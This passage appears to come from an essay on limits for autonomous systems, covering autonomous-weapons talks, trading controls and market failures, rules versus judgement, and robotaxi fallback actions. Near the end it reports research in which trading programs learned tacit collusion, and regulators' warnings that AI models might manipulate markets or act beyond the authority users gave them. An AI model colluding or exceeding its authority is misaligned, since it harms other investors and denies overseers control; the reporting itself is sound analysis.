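States also argued about predictability. The July draft required weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, as well as traceable and explainable. The final report contains none of these terms. In the September talks, the chair acknowledged that some delegations had problems with the terminology while others considered it a crucial condition for lawful use. One delegation pointed out that the words have separate technical meanings, and suggested that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would have been a workable compromise, because a commander needs to know how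 often a neural network is wrong in similar surroundings, but not why it picked out a particular vehicle.

The report keeps a requirement for human control, but negotiators changed the wording from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which could suggest that the control need not be human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise control. The report also keeps restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, from the Lieber Institute, concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing law.

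Its most useful achievement may be a common description of the weapons. Shortly before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether the description covers a system depends on what the system can do, not what its makers designed it for. On that reading, Phalanx would probably be covered, even while a sailor controls it directly.

The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system selects for itself. A weapon that selects within a class fits the description. This distinction is sensible for the drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks. People have chosen the target as long as the drones pursue the tanks that the brigade identified, but drones that can search the area for any tank are choosing for themselves within limits.

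Türkiye made the clearest statement in favour of limits set in advance. Before the text was final, it put on record that the paragraph on mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised beforehand. It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control. This is close to Wood's view. But Türkiye opposes a binding treaty, so under its approach each state would decide for itself how tight the parameters have to be.

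### The November review conference

The experts' report went to a CCW review conference in Geneva that ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited by Human Rights Watch, had reported that 70 parties favoured negotiating binding rules.

The main governments had set out their positions in September, in the United Nations transcript:

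- **Russia** saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It described human control as important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.
- **The United States** praised the report and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. It favoured voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- **China** supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a next step acceptable to everyone. It did not ask for a binding treaty.
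- **Austria** wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to begin. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the report at the last minute, and argued that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing.

The Russian and Austrian positions differ most over who checks the limits. If each state chooses its own form of control, a government can call an area of 1,000 square kilometres and a limit of 12 hours "control", and other governments have no standard for judging that claim. A treaty would provide a standard, though even the December draft left the numbers to states.

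Austria and six other countries proposed negotiating a treaty, and wanted to finish within a year. The proposal failed after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russia. Activists quoted by the Associated Press blamed the United States as well.

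The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that they may also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It still calls for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and for restricting the rest.

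Support is broader outside the convention. In October, 163 states voted for a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. But such resolutions aren't binding, and a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would not limit their drones. Those powers do take part in the convention's talks in Geneva, where any one of them can still block a binding text in 2028.

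## Order limits, kill switches and trading halts in automated markets

Financial regulators have gone further than the weapons negotiators. The law in the United States and the European Union requires firms to check orders automatically against limits before the orders reach an exchange, and exchanges add their own limits.

These limits help protect a firm from losing its own money, but they are also ethical constraints, because the firm's errors can hurt people who had no part in them. If a runaway program pushes a share price down by 10%, someone who happens to sell shares in that minute that had been worth £10,000 loses about £1,000. The buyer's gain doesn't compensate the seller. Limits can also make it harder to manipulate a market, for example by flooding it with orders that the trader intends to cancel. And they help to prevent disorder, in which prices swing so wildly that nobody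 can tell what a share is worth.

### The checks an order meets

Suppose a program should buy 1,000 shares at £10 each, but a fault makes it repeat the order endlessly. The orders meet these checks:

1. Price and size limits reject a single order that is too large or too far from the current price. They would stop an order for a million shares, but they let the repeated orders through because each is worth only £10,000.
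2. Credit and capital limits cap the total that a customer or the whole firm can have at stake. A £5 million cap blocks everything after the 500th order, provided it counts orders that are still waiting as well as completed trades.
3. Message limits cap how many orders a program may send per second. At 100 a second, the program needs five seconds to reach the £5 million cap.
4. A kill switch cancels all orders that haven't traded yet and blocks new ones. It can't undo trades, so the firm may be left with £5 million of unwanted shares.
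5. An exchange halt stops everyone from trading the share, including people who did nothing wrong.

The first three are pre-approved constraints with a runtime enforcer. A kill switch that a person has to press is a live override, and it comes too late if nobody notices the problem in time. If the firm sets the switch to trigger automatically at a certain loss, it becomes a pre-approved constraint too.

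### What the law requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

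The rule also ended "naked access", in which customers sent orders to an exchange under a broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. An expert panel supported this change in the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). (The CFTC regulates American futures markets.)

The EU's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and is more detailed. It requires all the firm-level checks in the list above, including a kill switch. Firms must test a new algorithm away from the live market, then start it under preset limits on, for example, the number and value of its orders. They must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the past six months. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.

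RTS 6 also requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially changes it. This is closer than the American certificate to the approval Devitt wants from commanders, because it concerns a particular program rather than a firm's controls as a whole. Under both rules, firms choose the main thresholds themselves, much as carmakers choose their own braking assumptions.

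### Knight Capital and the limit that nothing enforced

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To prepare for a new trading scheme, the firm installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new scheme reused the signal that activated it. The old code had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old code.

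So when 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading after filling them. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

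According to the SEC, Knight had several controls that might have helped:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automatic error emails | The system sent 97 before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them |
| Price cap of 9.5% from the market price | Didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | Not linked to anything that could block orders |
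| Position monitor | Relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Didn't exist |

The $2 million limit is the most instructive because it was sensible but did not constrain the router. Knight's final position was more than 3,000 times as large. Knight also lacked a simple check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have caught the fault.

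Without a procedure, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old code on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

In the annual certificate he signed in March 2012, Knight's chief executive had stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which neither he nor the eight senior employees who signed similar statements had intended. The review behind the certificate was more seriously flawed, because staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the people who signed were answerable for a risk that none of them had examined.

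Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was far smaller than the trading loss, which had already given every other broker a strong reason to check its router.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Citigroup had many more working limits than Knight when one of its London traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. He or she meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed that figure into the field for the number of units. The result was an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to it:

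| Amount | What happened |
|---|---|
| $248 billion | Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped it in the order system |
| About $7 billion | The trading algorithm's own controls blocked seven orders immediately |
| $163 billion | Other controls suspended 242 orders while they were being carried out |
| $1.4 billion | Sold on exchanges in 13 countries |
| Roughly $25 billion | Still active when the trader cancelled everything |

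At 08:56, the order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode without having to scroll past the first 18 lines. A second window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

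This trader was in the loop, had as much time as necessary and saw the figure that revealed the error. But few people would read 711 warnings, and traders who often dismiss harmless pop-ups will probably dismiss the one that matters. The trader eventually noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10, without help from the staff whose job was to watch for such errors. One monitoring team was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the error, and that desk didn't react to 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation.

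By then a broad index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

It is hard to choose a good order limit. The order system had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, but the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so much of it passed a limit that should have stopped it. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million. That is still about 1,500 times the average of $166,000 in the basket the trader intended, presumably because the desk sometimes needs to place very large orders. A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped all $444 billion at once. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk did not.

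When markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended active orders, and it did not properly review the setting afterwards. The change may well have been right in March 2020, but an expiry date would have forced someone to decide whether it was still right two years later.

Even so, Citigroup's limits kept more than 99% of the mistaken order out of the market. The algorithm's design also helped, because it spread sales over the whole day. If it had tried to sell everything immediately, the trader, who noticed the mistake after 14 minutes, would have been far too late.

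### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

Knight and Citigroup did not intend their trades. But on 6 May 2010 a fund company deliberately used a program that worked as designed, and US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

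At 2:32 pm in New York, when markets were already unsettled, the fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

Trading volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb, so the 9% limit was less cautious than it probably looked. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 4,500. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, raising the volume to 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyers have arrived. A minimum price would have made the program stop selling once the market fell below it.

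By 2:45 pm the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. These traders and the other short-term traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

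At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. People place "stop" orders in advance to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. If the exchange's computer calculates that a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it stops trading before they happen. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new price in an auction.

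The five-second pause worked well. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, testified that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose by more than 40 points, nearly 4%, in the next three minutes. Five seconds was too short for almost anyone to review the situation, but it gave other computers time to send buy orders. Someone had to choose the length of the pause long before the crash. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee praised the pause but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news caused a fall, and it recommended considering a second, longer pause for such cases.

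Individual shares had no such safeguard, and many kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, according to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. These were "stub quotes", unrealistic prices that market makers posted only because they were required to always quote a price. Many of the sellers were ordinary people who had placed stop orders to protect themselves from large losses.

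### When halts got in the way

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares and later refined them into a system called limit up-limit down. Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that a large company's shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the last five minutes, or within 10% during the first 15 minutes of the day. If the price stays at one of these limits for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for at least five minutes.

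The system faced its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after markets fell around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the most traded exchange-traded fund (ETF) was down more than 5% before US markets opened. An ETF owns a collection of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Its price normally stays close to the value of what it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

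On the morning of August 24, 2015, traders often couldn't tell what ETFs were worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that ETFs held there. Suppose half of a fund's value is in shares that haven't opened and could open up to 10% below their last price. The fund could then be worth up to 5% less than it seems, so a careful buyer will offer less for it. These lower offers can push the fund's price down to its limit and cause a halt, after which nobody can use that price to value anything else.

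Exchanges imposed 1,278 trading halts on 24 August 2015, 1,058 of them in 327 ETFs and similar products. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the investment company BlackRock, counted 773 halts triggered by rapid price rises and 505 by falls. About 60% of the halts therefore interrupted a rise, and Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that these prices were recovering from their lows. BlackRock sells ETFs and had an interest in blaming the rules, but its figures add up to the SEC's total. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC also found that limits on the reopening prices of halted securities left some orders unfilled.

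The halts can't explain all of the ETF price swings. Gerig and Murphy found that ETFs were much more likely to pause if their trading volume had jumped or the number of waiting orders had fallen sharply. They didn't test whether halts made pricing worse. InvestmentNews notes that the price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 swung violently even though all Nasdaq shares opened on schedule.

People disagreed about whether five-minute trading pauses were too long or too short. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee complained in 2011 that such a pause keeps a share closed even if buyers return after one minute. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought five minutes was sometimes too short, because shares and ETFs reopened before the rest of the market had settled and immediately halted again. Both could be right, since the useful length of a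 pause depends on what caused the fall. The exchanges have since adopted common rules that allow a halt to be extended, with a wider range of permitted prices, if buyers and sellers still don't match.

### Limits that are safe alone and unsafe together

In the Flash Crash, many trading firms' programs shut themselves down when prices moved too far or data looked wrong, and stayed off until senior staff had reviewed the situation. This was a prudent fallback for each firm, but these programs supplied many of the market's buy orders, so when they stopped together, hardly any buyers remained.

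Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy a share. The most cautious one stops buying after a 1% fall, the next after 2%, and so on up to 10%. Heavy selling pushes the price down by 1%, and the first firm withdraws. The same selling now meets only nine buyers, so the price falls further and the second firm withdraws. Each limit would pass a review at the firm that set it, because its reviewers can't see the other nine. The Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions in San Francisco were a similar case.

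The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them.

Someone with a view of the whole market therefore has to approve some of the limits. After the Flash Crash, regulators made market makers quote prices reasonably close to the market, which effectively banned stub quotes. Pausing trading in a share on every exchange at once also helps, because a share halted on only one exchange can fall further on another that has fewer buyers. Regulators could go further and ask firms for their shutdown thresholds, to see how many would stop trading at the same point. Firms would object, with some reason, because a rival that knew the thresholds could try to trigger them.

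### Slowing the market down

Order limits and trading halts are meant to contain the effects of fast trading rather than discourage it. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, proposes a way to remove much of the reason for speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

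Suppose one trader is 10 microseconds faster than another. In a continuous market, the faster one wins every race to trade on public news. If the exchange matches orders every tenth of a second, that advantage matters only when the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, both orders arrive in time, and the trader who offers the better price wins.

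Budish and colleagues studied brief price gaps between the E-mini and an ETF that tracks the same index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, because competition had made traders faster, but the profit from a typical gap had hardly changed. This supports their view that the market's design causes the race for speed. Aquilina and colleagues' later estimate of the savings for investors also supports this view. But few exchanges have tried batch auctions as their main way of trading shares, and Taiwan's, which matched orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

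The American exchange IEX uses a speed bump, a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long that delays orders by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain waiting orders before a faster trader can exploit their old prices. Edwin Hu, an economist then at the SEC, found that market quality improved after IEX became a full exchange in 2016.

The effect of an order delay depends on its design. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha delayed most orders by a few milliseconds but let traders who post prices and wait for others to accept them send some orders without delay. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that these traders could use the delay to avoid unfavourable trades, and that trading costs rose across the Canadian market.

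Neither design replaces order limits. In 45 minutes, a market with ten auctions a second would have given Knight's router 27,000 chances to trade.

### Collusion without an agreement

All these controls screen for orders that are too large, too fast or badly priced. Trading programs might also harm other investors with orders that look normal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit competition, but programs that learn by trial and error may end up limiting it without an agreement.

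To see why they might, suppose two funds both know that a share priced at £10 is worth £12, and that every 1,000 shares they buy between them push the price up by £1.

| Shares each fund buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | £11.00 | £500 each |
| 700 and 500 | £11.20 | £560 and £400 |
| 700 and 700 | £11.40 | £420 each |

Each fund does better by buying 700 shares, whatever the other does, so competition leads both to buy 700. If both buy fewer, they earn more, but the people who sell to them get 40p less per share and the price is further from the share's real value.

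In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs would learn to limit their trading. They simulated a market with a few informed traders, other investors who traded for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who set the price. Each informed trader was a separate program that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how profitable each one is. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which raised their profits. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

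The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could infer from the price whether a rival had traded aggressively. They learned to trade cautiously as long as the price looked normal, and heavily for a while if it didn't, which made aggression unprofitable, much as in a human cartel. When there was a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for this to work. But a program that tried a large order and lost money through bad luck gave that action a low score and rarely tried it again. Since all the programs learned in the same way, they all came to trade cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

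The second case is harder for the law, because the programs don't respond to one another and nothing resembles an agreement. A rule such as "never coordinate with a competitor" would not help, since every program would comply with it. A regulator could instead test programs together and compare their profits with those in a competitive market, but it would need access to code that firms keep secret.

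The experiment shows that such collusion is possible, but not that it is happening in real markets. Its programs learned over very many rounds in a market with fixed basic rules. Real markets have many more traders and change constantly, which probably makes it harder for programs to learn to collude.

### Deciding beforehand who pays

Some limits determine who bears a loss that nobody can avoid. Cryptocurrency exchanges offer "perpetual futures", bets on a coin's price that customers make largely with borrowed money. A customer who bets £100,000 on a rise with £10,000 of her own loses all of her own money if the price falls by 10%. The exchange tries to liquidate her position, or close it, shortly before that point. If the price falls too fast for the exchange to do this in time, her losses exceed her £10,000, and an insurance fund pays the difference. If the fund isn't enough, many exchanges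 use "auto-deleveraging", in which software closes the winning positions of customers who bet the other way, usually starting with those who have the largest profits and the most borrowed money.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions within a day, the largest total on record, and several used auto-deleveraging.

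There is a good argument for closing winning bets when the losers can't pay. Each winner's profit is another customer's loss, so the exchange would otherwise have to find the money elsewhere or fail. The exchanges had published their rules beforehand, and customers accepted them when they signed up. But a customer with a winning bet may only be protecting herself. Suppose she owns £100,000 of a coin and bets £100,000 on a fall so that she can't lose either way. If the exchange closes the bet and the coin then drops by another 20%, she loses £20,000. The exchange's software has a record of the profitable bet but may have no data on the coins she holds elsewhere.

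Faulty prices also caused some liquidations. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to stay near $1 fell to about 65 cents, although it held up much better elsewhere. The liquidation software applied its rule correctly, but it valued collateral at Binance's own prices, so customers who had pledged this token appeared unable to cover their bets. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers affected by such price drops and changed how it values these tokens.

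### What supervisors say about AI in trading

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once. It also said a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or could manipulate a market or collude without anyone intending it. Order limits can reduce the damage from such strategies but can't detect them.

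FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where a person should be in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. Firms have to rely on the restrictions for agents that trade in microseconds, because people can't review those trades in time.

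## Predictable rules or judgement that adapts to the case

A firm that limits its trading program to £5 million per trade will sometimes block a sensible trade of £6 million. It could let the program assess each large trade individually, but then the program would sometimes approve a disastrous one. People who design cars, drones and AI assistants face the same choice between fixed rules and judgement. Judgement here means a machine's own estimate of what its approved aims require in a particular case, whether or not the machine understands anything.

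### What fixed rules are good for

The rule "never exceed 20 km/h within 30 metres of a school gate" is easy to test because an inspector can send the delivery van past a gate and measure its speed. To test "drive carefully near schools", the inspector would need hundreds of scenes and somebody to decide what counts as careful in each.

Other people can also plan around a fixed rule. A parent who knows the van's limit can tell whether there is time to cross. The rule also makes blame easier to assign, because a log that shows 24 km/h proves a breach. If the van had discretion, its maker could argue, perhaps correctly, that 24 km/h was reasonable on an empty street.

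The same rule slows the van at three in the morning, when the school is empty. It also allows the van to drive at 50 km/h when it is 31 metres from the gate and children are coming out onto the pavement. A longer rule could deal with both cases, but it would handle other cases badly.

### The vague edges of rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in 1958 with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the debate that followed. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. In a summary by Hart's critic Lon Fuller, reproduced in *Legal Theory*, a tricycle is an uncertain case that a judge has to settle by considering what the rule is for.

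Fuller thought that a rule's purpose matters even in its core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles was hardly meant to cover a memorial. A camera that enforced the ban by detecting vehicles would still report the truck.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart blamed the uncertainty on two human limits. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When somebody turns up at the park with a toy electric car, people have to choose between the child's fun and everyone else's quiet, which they can't have done earlier if nobody had thought of toy cars. Brian Bix notes in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*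 that Hart considered this openness an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its writers could not have foreseen.

That advantage depends on someone having time to interpret the rule, such as a park keeper who can think about the toy car for a minute. When a machine has a tenth of a second to act, whatever its software does in the uncertain case becomes the interpretation.

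### When it pays to decide beforehand

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of cost. In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires when it applies the standard afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to study the subject first, but standards usually cost more to use because the court and everyone who wants to comply have to work out what they require.

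Suppose that writing a rule for some situation costs £100,000, and that working out each case individually costs £20 more than applying the rule. The rule pays for itself after 5,000 cases. A fleet that passes 60,000 cyclists a day would reach 5,000 in two hours. A rule about aircraft making emergency landings on motorways might never be used that often. This is a good reason to write detailed rules for common situations and leave rare ones to a standard.

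Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity, so a rule can run to 50 pages and a standard can be one sentence. This distinction is useful for a neural network whose settings no longer change once it is in service. Engineers fix its behaviour beforehand, as with a rule, but nobody can look up what it will do in a given case. The people who approve it take on the burden of deciding early without the clarity that normally comes with doing so.

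Two years after a crash, a court can decide what "reasonable care" required and award damages, but its decision comes too late to prevent the injury.

### How often the unforeseen has to happen

An invented example gives some idea of how much depends on the frequency of unforeseen cases. Suppose a machine that follows fixed rules fails in 40% of unforeseen cases and never in ordinary ones. A machine that relies on judgement fails in only 10% of unforeseen cases, but also in 0.05% of ordinary ones. If *u* is the share of cases that nobody foresaw, the two fail equally often when:

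0.4*u* = 0.1*u* + 0.0005(1 − *u*)

The solution is *u* ≈ 0.17%, or about one case in 600. Below that share, the rules do better.

| Share of unforeseen cases | Failures per million cases, rules | Failures per million cases, judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40 | 510 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 600 |
| 0.17% (break-even) | About 670 | About 670 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 1,495 |

Judgement does worse than rules at the top of the table because ordinary cases are so common that even a tiny error rate causes many errors. The break-even point is therefore very sensitive to that rate. If better software cut the error rate from 0.05% to 0.005%, judgement would do better than rules once one case in 6,000 was unforeseen.

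People can also reduce the share of unforeseen cases by studying more situations before launch, or by restricting where and how long the machine operates, as a commander does with a drone.

#### Severity

The table counts every failure equally. Suppose instead that a failure in an unforeseen case does five times as much harm as one in an ordinary case. If 0.1% of cases are unforeseen, the rules then cause as much harm as 2,000 ordinary failures and judgement as much as 1,000, which reverses the table's ranking.

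Waymo's cars failed by being too cautious when they waited at dark junctions in San Francisco. Strict rules often fail in this way. A machine with wide discretion can fail in worse ways, because it is barred from fewer actions.

#### One error in every car

Averages also don't show how failures cluster. Suppose a new road sign confuses one human driver in a thousand. If 3,000 drivers pass it, about three will misread it. If engineers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sign will confuse their software, the expected number of errors among 3,000 cars is also three. But the cars all run the same software, so it's likely that either none of them will misread the sign or all 3,000 will.

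Waymo described a fleet-wide error of this kind from 2025 in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are supposed to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. They also have features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it and drove past while its lights were still flashing.

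The fault affected 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The features had not caused this problem before August, so a reviewer who checked only the new prediction method or only the old features could easily have missed it.

Shared software does make errors easier to correct. Once Waymo had a fix, it updated every affected car in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

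A plainly written rule has some advantage here, because a reader may spot a mistake in it before the cars act on it. But a bad rule spreads the same mistake across a fleet just as reliably as bad judgement does.

#### People who exploit a known rule

A published rule helps everyone plan, including people with bad intentions. If pedestrians know that a car always stops for them, a thief can stop it by standing in the road. If an enemy learns that a drone never strikes beside a school, it may park its radar there.

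Keeping the rules secret is a poor way to prevent people from exploiting them on roads, because a parent at a crossing needs to know them too. Secrecy makes more sense for a drone, provided that an independent reviewer can see the rules. Judgement offers less protection than it might seem to, because an attacker who has a copy of the software can try thousands of inputs until one produces a wrong decision, then use that input against every machine running the same version.

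### Choosing a fallback action

Every system of rules needs an answer for when the rules run out or the machine can't follow them. That answer is the fallback action, and people often speak of it as "the safe option", as if there were only one. None of the usual candidates is safe everywhere:

| Fallback action | Where it helps | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Quiet street | Railway crossing, or in front of a fire engine |
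| Pull over | Breakdown in traffic | Someone is under the car |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert and has time | The person is asleep |
| Land and disarm | Open field | Crowded square |
| Halt trading in a share | Faulty orders or a brief panic | Other prices depend on that share, as in August 2015 |

#### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco while carrying out its fallback action. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

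The woman was crossing against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

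The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Her body and legs made the wheels slip, the software detected that the car wasn't moving properly, and the car stopped again. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

According to the company's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise had designed its cars to pull over or stay put after a collision depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The software had an instruction to stay put, but triggering it depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit.

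The decision wasn't urgent, because the emergency had ended when the car stopped. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that Cruise was under pressure to clear the road quickly, because its stranded cars had drawn a lot of criticism.

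Waiting would have caused little disruption. If a company's cars have 1,000 collisions a year and wait 30 seconds after each, they block a lane for a total of about eight hours a year. A car that waits can also still pull over later. A car on a railway crossing would need an exception, but waiting should remain the default.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", and the name may not have helped. Koopman points out that the standard defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal.

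#### Rare for one car, regular for a fleet

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that with the updated version, the car would have remained stopped. It also estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, as Fortune (2023) reported. No person drives that far in a lifetime, but at that rate a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's cars had by June 2026 would have about 3 to 27 such crashes.

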